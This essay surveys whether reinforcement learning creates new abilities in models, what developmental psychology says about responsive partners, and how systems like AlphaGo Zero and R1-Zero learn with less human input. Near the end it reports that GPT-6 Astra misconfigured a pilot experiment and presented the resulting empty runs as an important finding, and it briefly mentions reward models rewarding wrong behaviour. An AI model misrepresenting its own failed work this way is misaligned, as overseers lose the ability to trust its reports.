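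This fits the view that pretraining supplies the capabilities, but doesn't prove it, since good pretraining would also help a model learn something new. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total computation increased.

### Shortcuts missing from the pretraining data

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, provide stronger evidence that training on feedback creates new capabilities, because they generated all the pretraining data. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with rules for replacing symbols. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained only single steps like these. In reinforcement learning, the model had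 to reduce a long string to one target symbol, and its reward depended only on the format and the final symbol. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The shortcuts started to become more common after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. The model increasingly reused shortcuts it had found earlier.

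The model improved faster at first when it imitated its own successful answers, but the gains soon levelled off. A successful answer can contain an invalid step, which the model then learns too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes.

The shortcuts still depended on the pretraining data. When that data contained few runs of consecutive reductions, the model hardly developed shortcuts, even if the total share of reductions was the same as in data that worked better. The new capability was solving some of the hardest problems within 256 tokens. The pretrained model might have solved them step by step if it had been allowed longer answers.

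Abdulsalam and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After training on demonstrations of single steps, it rarely solved problems that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly reduced "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, a shortcut that was neither demonstrated nor required in this training. The researchers gave the logic gates unfamiliar names, but Qwen's pretraining data probably covered Boolean algebra, so these results are weaker evidence of a new capability than those from the artificial language.

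### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied how a model learns to combine separate skills. Each skill was predicting what a function does to a string. For example, if f moves the first letter to the end and g capitalises everything, then f(abc) is bca and g(f(abc)) is BCA. The model first learned the functions one at a time. Reinforcement learning on combinations then taught it to handle unseen pairs and longer chains. The ability to combine skills also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already had that task's basic skills.

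Yuan and colleagues report that these results depended on the type of training. Next-token training on the same data produced none of them, and reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to combine those functions. The researchers also argue that base models catch up after many attempts only on tasks they were already fairly good at, which would explain why studies that rely on such tasks find no new skills.

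Mathematics shows a similar contrast. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two skills separately mostly failed at problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two others. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4% on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Practice on combinations sometimes isn't enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement on chains of three to five arithmetic problems unless the earlier demonstrations had included chains of two. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. A warm-up on combined examples raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. These results don't necessarily contradict Yuan and colleagues, because a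 few demonstrations can determine whether a model completes enough chains for reinforcement learning to start improving it.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that inventing a new kind of solution was harder for a model than combining old ones. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Its success rate on unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, rose from near zero to 60–70%, but it stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. This result comes from one small model and doesn't set a limit for larger ones.

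### Training for longer

NVIDIA researchers proposed prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) in 2025, arguing that enough training lets a model solve problems that its starting version can't solve even in many attempts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on varied tasks, took measures to keep its answers diverse, and periodically replaced the frozen copy of the model that it was penalized for drifting from. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they reported that the model's capabilities kept expanding on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others.

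Wu and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote ProRL, tested the released models question by question, mostly with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model failed, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it failed 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Much of the benefit was greater reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, first-try accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, although both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts.

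Some of the 48 gains may be luck. If a model solves a question in half of such tests, two tests of the same model will show a "gain" a quarter of the time and a "loss" a quarter of the time. Luck would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why losses were so much more common. Further training was not a simple fix, as NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance stagnated or even began to fall.

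A few worked solutions from a teacher may expand a model's abilities more than extra training does. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes three rounds of training. In each round, the model received about 20 teacher solutions to problems at the edge of its ability, followed by reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The models became able to solve more problems, but they learned from demonstrations as well as scores.

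### Rare or absent?

Most claims that a model couldn't solve a problem rest on repeated failed attempts. The pass@k formula shows that these failures prove little when successes are very rare.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 1,024 | At least one success in 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.7% | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

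An answer with a probability of one in a million would appear in only about 0.1% of trials with 1,024 samples, so sampling on this scale can't show that it was missing. Failures only put an upper bound on the success rate, which Wu and colleagues show is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence after n failures in a row. The bound is about 1 in 340 for 1,024 failures and about 1 in 2,700 for 8,192. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million failures.

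A researcher could instead calculate the probability that the starting model gives to a known solution. But any particular long text is improbable. On olympiad problems that only the ProRL model solved, the starting model gave tokens in another model's reasoning an average probability of about 71%. At that rate, an exact 1,000-token text has a probability of around 1 in 10¹⁴⁹. The model could write a correct solution in countless other ways, and nobody can add up all their probabilities.

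### Where "present" ends

The two sides can agree on all these results and still disagree about whether training elicited a capability or created one. The small model of Abdulsalam and colleagues had learned the replacement rules before reinforcement learning, but could not practically produce complete solutions to the hardest problems. This is elicitation if the capability consists of knowing the rules, and creation if it consists of producing the finished solution. Neither standard is useful when taken to an extreme, where knowing the alphabet counts as knowing every book or one failed attempt shows that an ability was missing.

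A sensible test of whether reinforcement learning creates a capability is whether the pretrained model could find it by search in the same number of attempts. To run this test, researchers could pretrain a model on fully known data that contains the parts of a type of solution but no complete examples. They would train one copy with reinforcement learning. A second copy would make the same number of attempts, graded by the same automatic check, and then learn to imitate any successes. If the second copy found almost nothing while the first learned to solve new problems of that type in a few attempts, reinforcement learning would have created the capability for practical purposes. If both did equally well, reinforcement learning would have added little beyond what search could find. Repeating the experiment with some parts removed from the pretraining data would show which ones pretraining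 has to supply.

Abdulsalam and colleagues have done much of this on a small scale. They compared reinforcement learning with imitation of successful attempts and varied the pretraining data. But their main sampling test gave the pretrained model about 82,000 attempts in total, probably far fewer than training used.

Most of the evidence for this view comes from verifiable rewards, not human feedback. Programs checked the results in the chess, symbol-replacement and circuit experiments. The backflip is the main case here where human judgements created a new ability. Human raters could help where an automatic check would fail every attempt, because they can favour the more promising of two wrong answers. But a reward model still has to score most attempts instead, and as the Pong players showed, it can reward the wrong behaviour once the learner starts doing things that people haven't judged.

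## The view that learners need a responsive social partner

Many developmental psychologists think that children learn from a person who notices what they are trying to do and responds to it. Such a person gives richer feedback than a rater who picks the better of two video clips, because the rater does not tell the learner what was wrong with the other one. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the classic statement of this view around 1930, arguing that every higher mental ability appears twice in a child's development, first between people and then within the child.

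Pointing was one of Vygotsky's examples. A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and its mother passes it over. At first the movement means something only to her. After enough repetitions, the baby stretches out a hand to make her fetch things, and the failed grasp has become a gesture. Vygotsky thought that reasoning develops in a similar way. A child first works through a problem by talking with an adult, then by talking aloud to itself, and finally in silence. The zone of proximal development was his name for the tasks a child can do with help but not yet alone.

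Researchers who apply this idea to machines make claims that differ widely in strength. Some say only that a partner makes learning faster. Others say that a partner makes some abilities possible, because the learner would not acquire them alone in a practical amount of time. A few say that only a member of a society can understand language, however well an outsider imitates it. An experiment in which a partner speeds up learning supports only the first claim.

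### Mandarin from people and from recordings

Young infants can tell apart speech sounds from any language, but between 6 and 12 months they become much worse at this for sounds their own language doesn't use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tested whether a little exposure to Mandarin could reverse this decline in American nine-month-olds. Native speakers read to the infants and played with them in 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. They made eye contact and used the infants' names. A control group had the same kind of sessions in English.

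The researchers then played each infant a repeating Mandarin syllable that sometimes changed to a similar one. They had taught the infants to turn their heads at a change by rewarding them with a mechanical toy. Guessing would give a score of 50%. Among the infants who completed the sessions and the test, the ten in the Mandarin group averaged 65.7% and the eleven in the English group averaged 56.7%. The Mandarin group did about as well as infants who had grown up in Taiwan. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few infants. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 16 percentage points for the difference between the groups.

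In a second experiment, infants had the same number of sessions with DVDs of the same speakers, books and toys. Fifteen watched and listened, and thirteen only listened. They heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables on average, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions, yet neither group did better than the English controls. In the University of Washington's announcement, Kuhl concluded that infants can pick up these sounds "but only if the language is produced by a human".

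The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the infants also paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, their attention averaged 3.5 in the live Mandarin sessions, 2.8 with video and 1.5 with sound alone. The video group paid more attention than the sound-only group but learned no more, which suggests that attention isn't the whole explanation. Still, both groups paid much less attention than the live group. A live speaker is also both present and responsive, and the experiment didn't separate these two factors. That would have required a speaker who sat in the room and followed a script whatever the infants did.

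Other evidence about recordings is mixed. *Social Interaction Affects Neural Outcomes of Sign Language Learning* describes deaf parents who tried and failed to teach their hearing children spoken English through television. But *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites a study in which three weeks of daily videos restored infants' sensitivity to faces of another race, and another in which a CD played at home restored sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms. Infants can evidently learn some things without a live partner, so the need for one may be specific to speech.

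### Responses timed to babbling

In *Social Interaction Shapes Babbling* (2003), Goldstein, King and West tested whether a mother's reactions could shape her infant's babbling. They took the idea from songbirds. Sturdy and Nicoladis (2017) explain in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* that a female cowbird moves her wing after hearing a song she prefers, and that this signal affects what the male learns to sing.

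According to Science News Explores' *The Social Side of Baby Talk*, 30 mothers took part with their infants, who averaged eight months old. After ten minutes of ordinary play, half of the mothers spent ten minutes responding to every sound their baby made by smiling, moving closer and touching the baby, without speaking. The other mothers behaved the same way, but the broadcaster KSL reports that they did so when Goldstein cued them, whether or not the baby had made a sound. This is a yoked control, in which a learner receives the same responses as another learner, but the responses are unconnected to its own behaviour. Both groups then returned to ordinary play.

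The babies whose mothers responded on time made more sounds, and the sounds were more like speech, whereas the yoked group did not change. *An Association Between Phonetic Complexity of Infant Vocalizations and Parent Vowel Hyperarticulation* reports that more of the sounds were syllables instead of bare vowels, and more were fully voiced. The mothers were silent while they responded, so the babies could not have been copying them; the timing of the responses made the difference. The yoked control makes this stronger evidence for responsiveness than the Mandarin study, although the experiment covered a single session.

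Sturdy and Nicoladis interpret the result as operant conditioning, in which a behaviour becomes more common because a reward follows it. If they are right, the mother's smile worked much like a score in reinforcement learning, and the experiment is better evidence for the value of feedback in general than for the need for a social partner. Goldstein's later study with Schwade, *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), is harder to explain this way. Mothers spoke to their 9.5-month-olds either in response to babbling or at unrelated times, and the infants who got timely speech began to use its sound patterns in their own babbling. Well-timed speech also gives a baby something to copy, while a smile can only encourage sounds the baby already makes.

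The partner may not have to be human. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* reports on an experiment in which Goldstein's group gave infants of seven and eight months a remote-controlled car. The car rolled forward and played a vowel sound either when the infant babbled or on an unrelated schedule. After ten minutes the car stopped responding, and the infants whose babbling had controlled it babbled at it and grabbed it more than any other group, including infants whose human partner had stopped responding. Goldstein suggests that babies may start with little more than a "contingency detector". The experiment measured what the infants expected of the car, not whether their speech improved. Kuhl and colleagues mention a similar finding in birds, which can learn songs they play to themselves by pressing a key.

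Children also don't seem to need constant conversation with their parents. Sturdy and Nicoladis note that in some cultures parents don't address children directly until the children start to speak, yet all typically developing children learn to speak. These children still live among people who talk and who respond to them in other ways. The infant studies are good evidence that responsive partners speed up early speech learning, but weaker evidence that such partners are necessary, since five hours of recordings may be too few for infants to learn from.

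### What a partner could give a machine

Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal brought this tradition into robotics as "socially guided machine learning". In *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, Thomaz and Cakmak argue that a robot that learns socially should be easier for ordinary people to teach, because people already adjust their help to a learner's skill, often without noticing. They add that a partner narrows down what the robot has to try. They object that most systems either depend on a teacher for everything or explore alone and receive only a limited signal, while children move between the two.

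Researchers compared learning alone with learning from a teacher using Leonardo, an MIT robot, and a puzzle box with a button, a slider and a switch. The right sequence of actions would turn the box's light blue, open its lid or play a song. Leonardo used reinforcement learning, either alone or with one of nine people who could suggest actions and name parts of the box. It reached its first goal after 3.6 actions on average with a teacher and 11.2 without. After guided learning, it was also better at opening the lid from new starting positions. But Leonardo learned more tasks alone, 10.4 on average compared with 7.6, and none of the teachers tried to teach it the song, which was the hardest goal.

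Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, offer a more precise account of what a partner adds. In inferential social learning, the teacher chooses what to show by thinking about what the learner knows, and the learner asks why the teacher chose it. Bayes' rule expresses the learner's half of this:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) · P(h′)

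Here h is a hypothesis, d is what the teacher showed, and P(h) is how probable the hypothesis seemed beforehand. P(d | h) is the probability that this teacher would have shown d if h were true, and the sum runs over all hypotheses h′ the learner is considering.

Suppose a child thinks that a toy is equally likely to have one function or two, and a teacher shows her one. If the teacher knows the toy well and wants to help, he would probably have shown a second function had there been one. If the chance that he would leave it out is 10%, the probability that the toy has only one function rises from 50% to 91%. But if something interrupts him after the first function, he would have shown just one in either case, so the probability stays at 50%. Gweon and colleagues describe experiments in which children behaved roughly like this, exploring a toy less after a knowledgeable teacher had shown them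 one function than when the teacher was interrupted or didn't know the toy.

Children also consider what a learner already knows when choosing what to show. When only 3 of a toy's 20 buttons played music, they pressed all 20 for someone who knew nothing about the toy, but only the 3 working ones for someone who knew that most buttons did nothing. A machine that treats a demonstration as another data point misses what the teacher communicated by leaving things out. Gweon and colleagues expect a machine that models its teachers to need fewer examples. They leave open whether chatbots, which can already explain photosynthesis to a seven-year-old, do something similar.

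A stronger argument is that any fixed dataset is limited. *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares the usual way of training AI to locking it in a room with a stack of books. The system can't learn a concept that isn't in the books, and the books go out of date. Drawing on child development, the paper proposes a system that gets the information it lacks by asking people, as the agent in the study did with photographs on social media. The argument shows that a learner needs new information, but new written sources could often supply it. A person is necessary only when nobody has written the answer down, or when the learner can't tell which source to consult.

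Colas and colleagues stayed closest to Vygotsky. In *Language and Culture Internalization for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022), they proposed agents that set their own goals and turn their exchanges with others into tools for thought. For example, an agent that had heard people describe its actions could recombine their words into goals that nobody had given it. On this account, partners make new abilities possible by changing what the learner can later do alone. They also suggested that language models could supply some of the cultural input, so their proposal doesn't require a person to be present throughout.

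### Understanding as membership of a society

The sociologist Harry Collins defends the strongest claim. In his book *Artifictional Intelligence*, quoted in Conversational Leadership's *Against Humanity's Surrender to Computers*, he predicts that no computer will be fluent in a natural language, or pass a severe Turing test, unless it is fully embedded in human society. He also predicts that incremental progress with current techniques will never embed a computer this fully. In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, Collins (2021) argues that this is because crucial parts of human intelligence, including a language that keeps changing, are located in societies. A machine that copies a single brain will therefore also have to copy the process by which people become members of a society.

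Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard method of detecting the waves. A physics professor had written it, and one of the physicists called it professionally done. They still decided not to pursue it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, and it resembled other attacks on relativity that their field no longer took seriously. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that experts develop such judgement mainly by talking in closed groups, whose conversations never reach a language model's training data.

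In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins concedes that language models come much closer to socialisation than older programs did. He could hardly avoid this concession, since he has long argued in his work on expertise that a person immersed in a group's language can pass for a member without ever practising its skills. He thinks the models still lack primary socialisation, the early years in a family that teach a child its first language and the difference between truth and lies. He attributes their fabrications to this lack, and describes post-training as an attempt to socialise them afterwards. He adds that models which understood speech and recognised objects well enough might one day acquire an equivalent.

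Laubrock's work is a problem for this explanation because probes could separate true statements from false ones using the internal representations of base models. The statements were simple, and representing the difference doesn't mean a model's output is guided by it, but a model that fabricates doesn't necessarily lack the distinction.

### Fluent models that never had a partner

Language models are a serious problem for the view that a learner needs a responsive partner. LIMA, for example, could hold a conversation although nobody had responded to its output during training. Chatbots are now fluent by any ordinary standard, and they became fluent through the kind of incremental progress that Collins had ruled out. Fluent language therefore does not require a live partner. Defenders of the view have three replies, each implying a prediction.

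One reply is that models need far more language than children do. In Kuhl's live sessions, infants heard about 6,600 syllables an hour. At that rate, a child who heard ten hours of speech every day would hear about 240 million syllables in ten years. Olmo 3's first stage of training used 5.5 trillion tokens, more than 20,000 times as many. If responsive partners explain part of this gap, a model trained on little text should learn more from a teacher who responds to its attempts than from one who says the same words regardless of those attempts. The gap alone is weak evidence that partners matter, because children can also see and touch what people talk about, and their brains have been shaped by a long evolution.

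Another reply is that the models are fluent writers but poor conversationalists. A model may have read thousands of tutoring sessions, but during pretraining no student ever told it that its own explanation had failed. *More problems of large language models* (2026) classifies 13 kinds of failure, four of which concern how models interact with people. If this reply is right, practice with responsive partners should improve skills such as noticing a misunderstanding more than additional transcripts would. The advantage could be small, since a few written dialogues helped LIMA a lot.

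Collins and Thorne offer the third reply, that models borrow their socialisation from the people who wrote the text they were trained on. They predict that models will do badly wherever people have not yet written down what they know. Their main example is an altered version of the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant chooses between doors. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, but language models were solving it about a year later. They attribute the change to what people had written about the puzzle in the meantime, or to manual corrections, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented a new version, on which models and people gave very different answers, and they expect that difference to disappear in the same way.

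This explanation can be made to fit any success, as can the assumption that every skill was somewhere in the pretraining data. A fair test would use new puzzles and a series of increasingly capable models whose training text all predates the puzzles. If the later models did better, new human writing could not be the reason. Abdulsalam and colleagues' small model found shortcuts that suggest training can take a model beyond what its text contains, at least in a narrow domain. Accepting the explanation also means giving up much of the original claim, because a machine that can borrow socialisation by reading doesn't need a partner of its own to learn what people have written down.

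Some developers now want to supply the missing interaction directly. Jin and colleagues argue in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) that models must learn from natural conversations with users to keep improving. When a user objects to an answer, their method treats the objection as guidance for a better one. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), propose agents that learn continually from long streams of their own experience. People are mostly part of the environment in this proposal, for instance when they report whether a cake tasted good. Only the first proposal depends on a partner in anything like Vygotsky's sense, and even its benefit might come from fresh information about what users want rather than from the partner's responsiveness. Developers could test this by training a second model on the same objections, paired with answers that had not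 provoked them.

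## The view that live human input can be left out

Two arguments support the view that machines can do without live human input. One is that text already contains what people have to contribute, so a model can learn from it without interacting with them. The other is that a machine can learn from the results of its own actions, and that human examples will eventually limit it. The arguments conflict over whether a machine can discover anything that nobody has written down.

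### People's contribution as stored in text

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik sees language models as a means of passing on what people already know, more like a library than a child. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) also compares them to markets. A price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, and a shopper can use it without meeting any of them. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. This would explain how LIMA could hold a conversation, since its training data included conversations between people.

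Farrell and colleagues point out that recent systems still need people, since they also rely on tens of thousands of paid raters and on users who know how to get useful answers. By their argument, a model can learn without a live partner only where people have already recorded what they know. They expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones.

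Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested this in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* by asking children, adults and language models to find new uses for objects. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 95%. Five language models chose it between 8% and 75% of the time. The models did better, at 59% to 83%, when they only had to say which objects go together.

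Yiu concluded that models "cannot expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve on conventional wisdom" as a child can. The results don't support such a general claim. The best model came within ten points of the children, which should not have happened if learning from text ruled out this kind of invention. *AI as Social Technology* restated the view in 2026, after newer models had appeared, and still treats it as a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

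Gopnik thinks a machine could become an inventor. She told Big Think that it would need "embodied active, curious intervention and experimentation on the real world". Advocates of learning from experience want to build machines that do something close to this.

### Experience in place of human data

In their essay on the "era of experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from the results of their own actions. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They think human data is running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that more of it would not be enough, since no dataset contains a theorem that nobody has proved. The Decoder links the essay to Sutton's earlier argument, the "bitter lesson", that methods which learn using massive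 computation eventually beat methods built on human insight.

Silver and Sutton also argue that an agent can't learn strategies that its raters fail to appreciate, because a rater who judges a plan by reading it will mark down a good plan that looks wrong to him. They would score the plan's consequences instead. A fitness adviser's reward could depend on the user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor's on exam results.

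Supporters of this view use AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs a computer can check, as their main example from mathematics. AlphaProof generated about 100 million formal proofs by practising against the checker, but it started with about 100,000 written by people.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo also began with human examples, learning to predict the moves of strong players from about 30 million positions. It then improved by playing against itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given no human games. It started from random play, played itself 4.9 million times in three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

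AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network, which looks at a position, predicts the winner and gives each move a probability. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, and the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Leaving aside a small penalty on large parameters, training then lowers this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and v is the network's prediction of z. For each move a, p(a) is the network's probability and π(a) is the share of the search that went to it. The second term has the same form as the loss in pretraining, but the examples to imitate come from the program's own search instead of people. The improved network then guides a better search, which supplies better examples.

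Playing against itself also keeps the program from failing at every attempt, which would teach it nothing. One of the two copies wins however badly they both play, and the opponent improves as the program does.

The 100–0 score exaggerates the harm done by human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. For a fairer comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

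However, Go is an unusually favourable case. Its rules fully determine what follows each move and who has won, so a program can play any number of practice games without ever misjudging the result. No similar rules define good English. Two untrained models that communicated only with each other might develop a code that worked between them, but nothing would steer it towards a language that anyone else speaks.

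### Reasoning without demonstrations

The nearest equivalent among language models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a pretrained model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave the base model problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format, without using demonstrations or ratings. The model's first-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it rechecked its steps more often. But its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese.

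To build R1, the model they released, the developers started again from the base model, this time including human-readable examples. They first trained it on a few thousand solutions in a natural, conversational style, which people had helped to prepare. After a round of reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 800,000 demonstrations, roughly 200,000 of which covered tasks such as writing and answering factual questions. A last round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

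| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after the readable examples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, judged by a model) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

The finished model was hardly better at mathematics than R1-Zero, so the restored stages added little where a program could check the answer. They greatly improved answers that had to suit a reader. On AlpacaEval, about two-thirds of the rise from 50.1 to 87.6 came in the last round, when the reward models were in use. A model also judged the answers on that test, so the scores don't measure how much people would have liked the improvement.

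R1-Zero also depended on people much more than AlphaGo Zero did. Its pretraining text was full of worked solutions. Guo and colleagues add that some web pages in that text contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, which could have passed on what those models had learned from demonstrations and ratings.

### Problems that a model writes for itself

R1-Zero still depended on people to supply its problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write coding problems and then solve them. In some problems, the model was given a program and its input and had to find the output. In others, it had to find an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself. A Python interpreter ran the code and checked the answers.

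A model rewarded for every valid problem it wrote could keep writing trivial ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore set the reward for each problem at 1 minus the share of the model's own attempts that succeeded, or zero if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. A problem that the model solved one time in ten earned 0.9. One 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, using only coding problems, improved its average on mathematics tests by 15.2 points.

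*R-Zero*, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), used no interpreter to check answers. One copy of a model wrote mathematics problems and another solved them, and the solver's most common answer to each problem was treated as correct. The problem-writer's reward was highest when half of the solver's answers matched the most common one. Scores rose, but as the problems got harder, the share of answers treated as correct that were actually right fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. With no outside check, the solver was increasingly trained on its own wrong answers.

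*Dr. Zero* (2026) extended the approach to questions that need a search engine. A model wrote increasingly hard questions for another copy of itself to research, and the resulting system matched or beat search agents trained on human-written questions.

| System | Human input removed | Human input that remained |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-designed descriptions of the board | Rules, scoring |
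| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Demonstrations and ratings after pretraining | Pretraining text, problems with answers, checking programs |
| Absolute Zero | Demonstrations, ratings, practice problems and answers | Pretraining text, Python, the kinds of problem to write |
| R-Zero | Practice problems, answers and any outside check on them | Pretraining text, the instruction to write mathematics problems |
| Dr. Zero | Practice questions and answers | Pretraining text, a search engine and the documents it searched |

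All four language models needed pretraining on an enormous amount of human writing before their developers took people out of later training. The argument for learning from experience therefore depends partly on stored human text, at least until someone trains a capable language model without such text.

Learning during training is also different from learning on the job, which Silver and Sutton want agents to do throughout their lives. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complex board game to measure whether models learn from experience, and the results suggest that they struggle to. In a later issue, however, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This improvement was from one model to the next, and developers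 had to produce each new model.

### Mathematics beyond the human record

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were proving things that no person had proved. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports on a proof by an OpenAI system about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between elementary particles. One version of the proof can be checked by Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed this version in November, while the written proof, 1,147 pages long, remained unreleased. Lean can't replace this human input, because it confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and someone has to decide whether that statement captures the physics.

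Yiu's claim that models can't expand on what people know is therefore no longer true of mathematics. The idea that models are cultural technologies is harder to refute. Farrell and colleagues suggested that models might find connections across human knowledge that no individual could see, and a new proof could come from combining known methods in that way. It could also come from long practice against a checker, as Silver and Sutton would expect. Both could have contributed, and working out how much each did would require knowing how OpenAI trained its models.

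OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. It reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems written by mathematicians, and had already helped to solve long-open problems. Unlike the Allen Institute, which publishes both for Olmo 3, OpenAI doesn't publish its training text or full recipe, so outsiders can't tell how many expert solutions, human ratings or specially written problems its models learned from. The new proofs show that a model can go beyond the human record, but not that it did so without live human input.

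### Work that no program can mark

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that, in results from October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

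Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A program could have confirmed that the experiment ran and that the percentages were right, but noticing that the result was meaningless required understanding the experiment's purpose.

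Newer models did not change this conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. This 17-point difference suggests that the benchmarks fail to measure much of what the work requires.

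Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but when they tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. If they are right, training without people works best for tasks that depend little on human judgement.

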